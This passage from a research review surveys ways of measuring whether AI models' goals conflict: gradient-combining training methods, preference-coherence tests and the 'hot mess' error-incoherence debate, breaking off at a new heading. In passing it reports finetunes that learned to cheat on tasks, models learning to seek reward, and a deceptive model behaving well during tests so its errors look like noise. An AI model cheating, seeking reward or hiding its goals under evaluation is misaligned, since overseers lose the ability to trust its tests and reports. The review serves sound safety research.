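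Chen and colleagues found that plain CAGrad could overcorrect. Suppose a user gives quality a weight of 0.8 and conciseness 0.2, but CAGrad builds its correction from 0.1 quality and 0.9 conciseness. The new method, RACO, caps each share at the user's weight, which leaves quality at 0.1 and lowers conciseness to 0.2. Conciseness then makes up two thirds of the mixture instead of nine tenths, so the correction still favours the objective the user cares less about, but not by as much. RACO then restores the correction to its usual length. Chen and colleagues prove that training with this rule approaches a point where no small step improves the user's weighted objective.

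The training method RACO was tested on 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60% of the pairs, people rated the longer summary higher, so quality and conciseness favoured opposite summaries. RACO improved both objectives, while two other methods generally improved the one with the larger weight and made the other worse.

The data limit how far any method can go on this measure. For each pair and each objective, Chen and colleagues calculate a margin between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly the model favours the winning summary. When the objectives favour opposite summaries, the two margins always add up to exactly 1. When they favour the same summary, the margins can add up to nearly 2. If the test pairs have the same mix as the whole set, the average margins for quality and conciseness can't add up to more than

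0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

Any improvement in the total must come from the 40% of pairs on which the objectives agree. This limit applies to choosing between existing summaries, but a model writing its own may produce one that is both shorter and better.

Chen and colleagues also trained four models to be helpful and harmless, and had another AI model compare RACO's results with those of two rival methods. With the two goals weighted equally, RACO's win rates ranged from 47% to 71% and were slightly below half in three of the eight comparisons.

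*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines gradients from separate rewards. When the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, it adjusts both, as PCGrad does. When one objective has priority, as correctness does over length, it changes only the other objective's gradient. It also adjusts gradients that don't conflict, so that a large one doesn't dominate a small one. If one gradient is nine times as large as the other, the method shifts the update towards a mixture in which the ratio is only three to one.

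| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| GD²PO | 5.17 | 6.46 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Balancing the compatible gradients produced most of the improvement, and repairing the conflicting ones contributed less. This agrees with Lu and Jiang's finding that objectives can interfere even when their gradients hardly conflict. However, Fang and colleagues ran this test on only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and used two rewards at a time.

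Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, report a late "tug-of-war" between rewards in a model that picks out and explains technical terms in online product descriptions. Their method beat GDPO by about 6.5% on completeness and was slightly more accurate. They credit this partly to projecting the gradients onto directions at right angles to each other, in order of priority. As written, though, that step has no effect. For example, the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1) give the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradients sum to (3, 1), and projecting that sum onto the two directions and adding the results gives (3, 1) again. Any benefit must come from the other parts of the method, which limit how far the update can go in each direction and smooth the rewards. OrthAlign also uses right angles, but it uses them to restrict which weight changes a later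 objective can make.

### Giving credit to each subtask

Objectives can also seem to conflict because training penalizes one skill for another's failure. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, give the example of two attempts at a simulated science experiment, both with a reward of 0.4. In one, the agent fails to collect everything it needs. In the other, it collects the right items but misreads the result. GRPO rates the two attempts equally and applies the same signal to every step, so it can't encourage the collecting while discouraging the misreading.

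The method has the agent grade each of its attempts from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of subtasks, then splits each attempt's reward among the subtasks in proportion to the grade minus 1. Suppose the subtasks are collecting and interpreting, and the attempt that failed at interpreting gets a 5 for collecting and a 2 for interpreting. Its reward of 0.4 splits into 0.32 for collecting and 0.08 for interpreting. If the other attempt has the same reward and the opposite grades, the average for each subtask is 0.20, so the first attempt is 0.12 above average at collecting and 0.12 below at interpreting.

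If the method added these signals with equal weights, they would cancel. To prevent this, the agent also names the step at which each subtask succeeded or failed, and training concentrates each signal around that step. The grades only divide the reward, so the agent can't raise its total by grading itself generously.

| Task | Gain over GRPO | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 11.5 points | −11% |
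| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 9.8 points | +139% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | Within noise | +126% |
| DeepResearch (long research reports) | Within noise | +64% |

The agent also reflects on failed attempts and retries them, which plain GRPO doesn't do, so we can't attribute all of these gains to splitting the reward. The gains were largest where subtask signals within an attempt often had opposite signs. Terzolo and colleagues suggest monitoring how often this happens to tell whether splitting the reward is worthwhile. This frequency doesn't measure goal conflict, however, because collecting items and interpreting results both serve the same experiment. An agent can be good at one and bad at the other without the two interfering.

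### Conflict between rewards and conflict between goals

Completely eliminating interference between rewards wouldn't show that the trained model's goals were free of conflict, because rewards are often crude proxies for what their names suggest. Lu and Jiang's helpfulness reward is a word count that stops rising at 120 or 150 words, so it conflicts with conciseness by design. Their harmlessness reward comes from a toxic language detector, on which the model already scored 0.999 before training. We can't learn much from either reward about whether a model that wants to help people would have to be less careful or less brief.

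Training can also give a model goals that don't correspond to its rewards. The model that wrote four-token summaries had severe interference between its training objectives, but it may have had no internal conflict if it had learned only to be brief. Another model might score well on every reward by learning to be helpful on some prompts and cautious on others, and then have conflicting goals on a prompt that calls for both. A third might learn to seek reward itself, a goal that some kinds of training can spread.

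Gradient conflict is an especially poor guide to a finished model's goals, because gradients show how changing the weights would affect each reward, while goals have to be inferred from how the model behaves with the weights it has. Suppose training maximizes the sum of two rewards and reaches the best possible compromise. No small change to the weights can then improve the sum, so the two gradients must cancel. Unless both are zero, they point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1, the strongest conflict the measure allows, even though the model has reached the best trade-off.

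## Do a model's choices fit one consistent set of goals?

A finished model's choices are the easiest evidence to collect about its goals. Other evidence comes from measurements of its internal states and inconsistency in its errors. If one ranking of the options fits nearly all the model's choices, the model has high goal coherence, at least on that test. No single ranking can fit all of its choices if its preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

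A reliable measure of goal coherence should meet four criteria:

- It gives about the same result when someone repeats it, even with the options in a different order or the question in different words.
- It distinguishes conflict between goals from random noise, ambiguous questions and indifference.
- Its scores are comparable between systems.
- It predicts what the system will do outside the test.

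The second criterion is the hardest to meet, because a system with consistent goals may still give different answers to the same question. A delivery robot with two equally good routes may go left one day and right the next. If asked to deliver a parcel "early", it may interpret this as before nine one time and before the deadline another. Counting either case as conflict would overstate how much the robot's goals conflict.

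None of the criteria requires good goals. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer A or B. The researchers drew the pairs from 500 statements, presented the options in both orders, and recorded how often each model picked each statement.

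They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the method treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. For example, if x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 73% of the time. The test of coherence is how well the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit.

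These predictions became more accurate, and cycles became rarer, as models became larger and more capable. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three statements, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the method with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices.

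Some of these consistent rankings had disturbing contents. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

This may not be a real preference, however, because the test had no neutral option. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, note that when other researchers added one to a similar test, GPT-4o chose it every time. Without it, the models' answers may have depended on weak associations with country names. Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always picks the option labelled A look the same as a model with no preference, because both score 50% on every pair.

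*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found similar effects when twelve models chose between investments. The models ranked the investments almost perfectly consistently. But moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. If this also happens with statements about the world, the order of a fitted ranking is more trustworthy than the distances between its entries, which exchange rates between lives depend on.

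### Making one option better

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of statements doesn't show whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by varying the statements. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers the improved A to the original but not to B, its preferences form a cycle.

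The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-tier ladder. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. People revised some of the ladders, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was a clear improvement. This left 100 ladders.

Each model then compared every tier with each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. It made each comparison 20 times, half with the options in one order and half in the other. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven tiers over one fixed statement. A curve passes if it never falls as the tiers improve. For example, a model that picks tier 4 in ten trials out of 20 and tier 5 in nine fails on that curve. The table shows the share of curves that passed when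 models answered at once and when they reasoned first.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average over all 16 model configurations was 59.5%. But when the models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They could tell which tier was better, but their choices didn't consistently reflect this when they compared the tiers with something else.

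To check whether the tiers affected the models' choices at all, the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons, predicting each choice from the tier and the fixed statement, and tested it on the other 20%. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% after the researchers shuffled the tier labels. So the models generally chose the ladder's statement more often as its tier improved, but with many local reversals.

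This is consistent with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study. Three statements picked at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, so a small inconsistency rarely changes their order. Neighbouring tiers of a ladder are close enough in value that small inconsistencies show up.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that reasoning matters more than scale. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model with reasoning on did better than both larger models with it off, and the medium-sized Mini beat the largest model in both modes. The evidence for reasoning is weak outside that family. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 4 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 points for Nemotron, and lowered it by 9 points for GLM-4.5. The comparison by size is also hard to interpret, since developers often train smaller models to imitate larger ones.

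Another weakness of the pass rate is that a completely flat curve passes. A model that picks the ladder's statement in all 20 trials at every tier may be perfectly coherent, since even a poor generator might be better than the alternative, but such a curve hardly tests its coherence. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and also some of the flattest curves. With reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Reasoning also reduced this share in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of the benefit of reasoning may come from flatter curves.

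At the other extreme, the base version of GLM-4.5, which had no training as a chatbot, passed on only 10% of its curves, even though the tiers helped predict its choices on 99% of the ladders. The researchers read this model's preferences from its output probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure and its score isn't really comparable with the others.

They also found that pass rates were lowest for religion and personal freedom, and suggest this is because models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That explanation is plausible, but only four of the 100 ladders covered those two subjects.

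### Asking the same question twenty times

Graham and colleagues call two answers incompatible if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both". They keep their 175 questions short and clear to prevent different readings, and give each one either high stakes or an obvious good answer to make indifference unlikely. For example, one question asks whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. The models can answer in their own words, so a model that finds a question unclear can say so every time and still count as consistent.

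Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that were compatible with each other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the score is the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

and eᴴ is the effective number of positions that the model takes. If all 20 answers agree, this number is 1. If they split evenly between two positions it is 2, and if only one answer disagrees with the other 19 it is about 1.2.

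Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of 1.06 positions per question. The researchers compared them with narrow finetunes, which were versions of GPT-4.1 given further training on one specialized kind of example. One finetune, trained to write insecure code without mentioning the security flaws, took about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

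Safety researchers use such finetunes as stand-ins for misaligned AI systems. They usually count how often a finetune gives a harmful answer, which doesn't distinguish a model with a stable bad goal from one that switches between personas. For example, earlier researchers trained a model on harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and reported that it adopted Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that the model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. This looks more like a strong association than a persona with its own goals.

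Lower ability may explain some of the contradictions. The insecure-code model scored 16 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a mathematics test, and another finetune that had learned to cheat on its tasks scored 20 points lower. But the Hitler model lost no ability and still contradicted itself. Adding longer reasoning to the training examples reduced the contradictions in all three models without eliminating them. In two other finetunes that had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency to its original level. The researchers ran too few such trials to determine which part of narrow training reduces consistency.

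The judge was fairly reliable. When it sorted the same answers again in a different order, it reached the same verdict 92% of the time on whether they contained one position or several. The researchers also asked 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. Where a model's answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was among answers to the same wording, so the wording had little effect.

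The researchers acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent. Many of the questions resemble those that developers train chat models to answer in a particular way. The method also compares only answers to the same question, so it misses contradictions between answers to different questions. A model that always says safety matters more than speed, but always recommends the fast route past a school, would get a perfect score.

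### Afriat's efficiency index

Economists measure contradictions across different choices using a method from Sydney Afriat's work on revealed preference, the idea that what people buy shows what they prefer. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they must like the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they must like the first more, because they could have bought the other and had money left to buy more.

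Suppose a shopper has £10 on each of two days:

| | Apples | Pears | Bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 each | £2 each | 2 apples, 4 pears | £5 |
| Tuesday | £2 each | £1 each | 5 apples | £8 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket for £5 but chose Monday's, and so prefers Monday's. On Tuesday the shopper could have bought Monday's basket for £8 but chose Tuesday's, which shows the opposite preference, so no utility function fits both purchases.

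The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids such contradictions, including those that arise through a chain of several purchases. Afriat's theorem states that a set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function explains all of them. The efficiency index then measures how far the purchases are from satisfying it. It shrinks every budget by a factor e and counts a comparison only if

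cost of the other basket ≤ e × budget.

Monday's comparison counts if e is at least 0.5, and Tuesday's counts if e is at least 0.8. Just below 0.8, Tuesday's comparison no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

The index depends only on the comparison that is easiest to remove from the worst contradiction, so it leaves out the larger saving of £5 on Monday. It can also be the same for one contradiction among 25 purchases as for twenty. Andrews adds that the index can equal 1 despite a contradiction if the other basket costs exactly the whole budget, though drawing the prices at random makes this practically impossible. A money-pump index instead measures how much an adversary could extract from the shopper, which here is £5 + £2 = £7 of the £20 spent. It is positive whenever there is a contradiction, but a small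 change in a purchase can make it jump.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied Afriat's index to four models. In one task, each model decided 25 times how to divide 100 points between two accounts. The accounts had different exchange rates, and only one account would pay out. The table shows the average index over 100 runs.

| Model | One decision at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
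|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

In comparable experiments, people averaged between 0.88 and 0.98. The two large models scored higher than that in every format. The small models' scores depended heavily on the format, though the format presumably didn't change their preferences. Telling a model to act as a person of a particular age, sex or occupation had no significant effect on its index.

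A near-perfect index is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple rule can achieve it. A program that always puts 50 points in each account would score exactly 1, since spending a fixed share of the budget on each good maximizes a well-known utility function. The test is also easier to pass with two goods and few decisions. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 decisions about three goods. Their average index was 0.87, and only 20 of them were fully consistent. Because their test was harder than GPT-4o's, comparing the two scores directly would understate how consistent the people were relative to the model.

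### Scoring the measures

| Measure | Same result when repeated | Separates conflict from noise, ambiguity and indifference | Comparable between systems | Predicts behaviour outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted utilities | Partly: the order of the options affects answers | Poorly: models can't say they are indifferent | Mostly: all models see the same statements | Partly |
| Ladders | Partly: one changed answer can fail a curve | Partly: an audit removes unclear steps, but noise remains | Partly: flat curves pass easily | Untested |
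| Repeated questions | Mostly: the judge's groups are stable | Mostly, if the questions are as clear as intended | Partly: most chat models score close to 1 | Untested |
| Afriat's index | Yes for large models, no for small ones | Poorly: a slip in arithmetic looks like a conflict | Only with the same budgets and goods | Untested |

A researcher who wants to know whether a model contradicts itself could combine repeated questions, which show whether the model's answers are stable, with ladders, which show whether the stable answers fit together.

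The entry for fitted utilities in the last column comes from a test in which Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the test only measures how well fitted utilities predict a model's written answers about hypothetical situations.

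### Stated preferences and goals that guide action

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which people show through choices with real consequences. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as measuring stated preferences. Researchers sometimes use "revealed" more loosely. *Alignment Revisited*, a 2025 comparison of the two kinds of preference, applies the term to a model's choices in detailed hypothetical scenarios.

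*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models picked one of two questions and then answered it. More capable models produced fewer cycles (correlation −0.67), which supports the earlier finding about scale. However, some models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. Because the researchers randomized the positions, this bias makes choices look random and produces cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, which used tasks from various occupations, excluding the biased models left almost no trend.

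Wang, Lobanova and colleagues keep the biased models in their main result because a cycle of preferences is incoherent whatever causes it. Keeping them is reasonable when deciding whether to trust a model's choices, but less useful for finding goal conflict, because a habit of picking the first option isn't a goal that competes with another.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked each of their seven models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality, and others low. Other AI models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

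| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' choices between outcomes had been highly consistent, but the outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. The models were able to do better, since a direct instruction improved the work. They also took the sponsor's plans into account, because harmful plans made the work worse.

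A model's preferences may affect what it recommends without affecting how hard it works. A translator may care more about one charity than another and still work equally carefully for both, and developers train models to be helpful whoever benefits. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

Inconsistent rankings matter for goal conflict only if they affect what a model does. If a model's ranking of nationalities contradicts its ranking of policies but neither changes its actions, progress on one goal doesn't reduce progress on another. A model with a consistent ranking may still pursue conflicting goals in its work if the goals that guide that work aren't the ones it reports.

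## How much of a model's error is inconsistency and how much is a consistent wrong aim?

A model can fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by making different errors on each attempt. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that the usual fear about superintelligent AI, that it will relentlessly pursue a bad goal, assumes its behaviour will be "supercoherent". Yet people, who are highly intelligent, often undermine their own plans and change their objectives. Under the *hot mess* hypothesis, more intelligent systems behave less coherently, so an advanced AI would be more likely to fail through inconsistent behaviour than through consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

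*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reported the first evidence, a survey in which experts ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and, separately, by coherence. They tended to judge the smarter ones less coherent. A comment on the post objects that an agent may seem less coherent only because it no longer reacts to each stimulus in a fixed way, and that it may be more goal-directed. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how models fail instead of relying on expert judgements.

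### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a delivery robot should stop at a line. Half the time it stops 1 cm past the line, and half the time 3 cm past it. Its average stopping point is 2 cm past the line. The *bias* is the distance from the target to this average, and the *variance* is the average squared distance of the attempts from their own average. Here the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1. They add up to the average squared error, (1 + 9)/2 = 5:

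error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

For the robot this is 1/5, or 20%.

Statisticians often use the same formula to compare models trained several times on reshuffled data. Hägele and colleagues instead average over repeated attempts by one fixed model. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. On exam questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples before each question.

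For multiple-choice questions, the error is the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct probabilities, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If the model picks a single option, that option counts as having a probability of 1. The table shows the error for four ways of handling a question with four options.

| Behaviour over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
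|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Picks each wrong option equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Picks all four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Always gives each option 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues say a score of 1 means that errors are random, but random guessing scores only 0.5. In the last row, a model that always reports complete uncertainty gets the same score as one that always reports confidence in a wrong answer. This matters because their main results for these questions come from asking models for probabilities.

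In programming, each test of the finished code either passes or fails. If a test passes in a fraction p of attempts, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so error-incoherence is p. Error-incoherence is therefore 90% for a test that passes 90% of the time and 0% for a test that never passes, even if the model breaks the program in a new way each time.

### What the study found

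The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in summer 2025, when these models were current. The models answered difficult science questions (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU) and questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. They also tried to fix real software bugs in SWE-bench. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question or bug. For the exam questions, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples.

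The clearest result is that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every task and model. Models usually reason for longer on hard questions, so difficulty could explain some of this pattern. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, errors were also much less consistent in those where a model reasoned for longer than its median.

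This still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a bad start may cause both. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values distort their answers, describes a similar problem. On eight of nine estimation questions, Claude Opus 4.7's answers were less distorted when it reasoned for longer, but its first estimate seemed to affect both the length of the reasoning and the size of the distortion. Raising the effort setting, which directly changes the amount of reasoning, did reduce the distortion in two other tasks.

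Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long a Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy groups but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error.

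Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate an optimizer that moved a point in small steps towards the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the optimizer's next step and then had to take 2,048 steps by themselves. As model size increased, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error). The researchers conclude that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

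Two details weaken that conclusion. The smallest transformers lost the path and got stuck, which kept their variance low, so variance rises with size partly because larger models keep moving. The transformers also chose their steps deterministically, so the variance is across 4,096 different starting points, not across repeated attempts at the same problem.

### A growing share of a shrinking error

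Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |

The larger model's inconsistent error is 40% smaller, but its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from inconsistency, is more than twice as high because its consistent error has fallen by a larger proportion. Hägele and colleagues chose this ratio to separate the kind of error from the amount. It is a reasonable way to describe the remaining failures, but someone deciding whether the larger model will behave more erratically in use needs the amount of inconsistent error (the variance).

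### Averaging and longer reasoning

Averaging E independent attempts reduces the variance to 1/E of its original size and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. In the invented example, averaging four answers from the larger model would cut its variance from 0.06 to 0.015 and its error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. With 32 answers, error-incoherence would fall to about 4%, but the error would still be 0.042, of which 0.04 is bias.

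Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced their inconsistency, except with Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the rise in inconsistency when a model happened to reason for a long time. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models go back and correct mistakes, but companies don't publish how these budgets work.

Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world. It requires several complete attempts from the same starting point, and a robot that has driven into the road can't return to the kerb to try again. Some actions also have no sensible average. If half the attempts steer left around a lamp post and half steer right, averaging them steers into the post. An agent can generate several plans and vote on them before acting, or rehearse on a copy of a program, but rehearsal only helps if the copy behaves like the original.

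Voting may not help even when an agent can repeat its work. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 17 in earlier work on questions that models answered in a single response. An early wrong search often committed the agent to a wrong answer. Sixty-one percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it took nearly the same route every time, compared with 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

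Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning. When three of the models answered only if all three runs agreed, their accuracy rose to 87–88%, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. Some of the apparently consistent errors were scoring mistakes, such as marking "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

### Disputes over what the numbers mean

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts the finding about length but disputes the one about size. In most of the experiments, it notes, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as those of smaller models. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. One of the study's researchers replied that error-incoherence showed a robust increase with intelligence in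 two of three settings. Those two were the expert survey and the tiny transformers. Results were mixed in the third, which tested actual language models, so the critique is right about the models that matter most.

The critique also objects to the word "incoherence" because it suggests a muddled mind, while the study measured only whether errors repeat. Another of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team now uses "error-incoherence" and has narrowed some of its claims in the accompanying blog post.

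A more basic problem is that a model can err consistently without having a wrong aim. The critique points out that the small transformers had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. In theory, Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. If so, the bias they measured was largely failure to learn the task, and its decline reveals little about whether a model has goals its designers would reject.

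According to the critique, the study also "basically assumes away" AI systems that deceive their developers. A researcher on the study replied that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would count as bias. That is true once the system acts on its hidden goal, but if it behaves well during a test, its few errors could look like ordinary noise.

One commenter defended the study's approach, arguing that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should know which action serves that goal best and keep choosing it, so scattered failures are some evidence against such a goal. Another objected that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a perfect player would score as highly incoherent. This objection would matter in negotiations, games and creative work, but it doesn't affect the exam questions, where a competent system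 should always choose the one right answer.

The two sides also disagreed about why anyone should expect inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes step by step) consistently optimize anything. According to the critique, only a tiny fraction write grammatical English either, yet language models do so easily because developers train them to. The researcher who replied accepted the comparison and said that every useful property takes work. We therefore can't tell from this argument whether training will produce reliable optimization or the right objective first.

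Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that the study's method can't detect when a model's answers drift away from reality while staying consistent with each other. But the method would record such drift as bias if the researchers had up-to-date correct answers to compare with. It fails where no correct answer is available, a limit that Hägele and colleagues acknowledge for open-ended goals and hidden objectives.

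### Results from later models

Tests on later models show a good deal of consistent failure. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had four models attempt each of 50 SWE-bench bugs five times. For almost every bug, a given model succeeded in all five runs or in none. The last column of the table shows how much of each model's failure came from bugs for which it submitted five wrong fixes.

| Model | Average steps per run | Successful runs | Failures from bugs with five wrong fixes |
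|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 44% | 68% |
| Llama 4 | 28.6 | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3 | 65% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | 50% | 16% |

GPT-5 failed in 139 of its 250 runs, and 95 of those failures were on bugs it never fixed, so they contribute no variance. Even if the other 44 failures were spread as evenly as possible over the remaining bugs, inconsistency would account for only about a quarter of its error. GPT-5's runs were short, so this doesn't refute the finding about length. Across all models and bugs, a model was somewhat more likely to get all five fixes wrong on bugs where its runs were shorter (correlation −0.26).

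In one case, a program silently converted a table column to another format, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude added a warning but left the conversion in place. By Hägele and colleagues' measure this error is pure bias, but Claude made it because it misread the bug report. Prompting models either to state their understanding of the bug or to write a test before editing made almost no difference to the success rate.

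In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured inconsistency without dividing it by error. They ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in tests of web research and customer service. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 minus four times the variance of its outcomes. Four successes in five runs give a consistency of only 0.36. Consistency remained low even in the newest models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. This supports the claim that scale alone doesn't eliminate inconsistency, and the result can't be an artifact of dividing by a shrinking total error.

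Inconsistency may also be concentrated in a few tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), scores for a Claude Sonnet model had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeated runs of the same task. Scores on the median task hardly varied between runs, while scores on about a quarter of the tasks varied a great deal.

"Systematic" error can also mean a pattern across questions instead of across repeated attempts at the same question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that leading models consistently overestimate how long scientific advances will take. A model could overestimate on every question and still give a different date each time it answered the same one.

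### Is variance a sign of conflicting goals?

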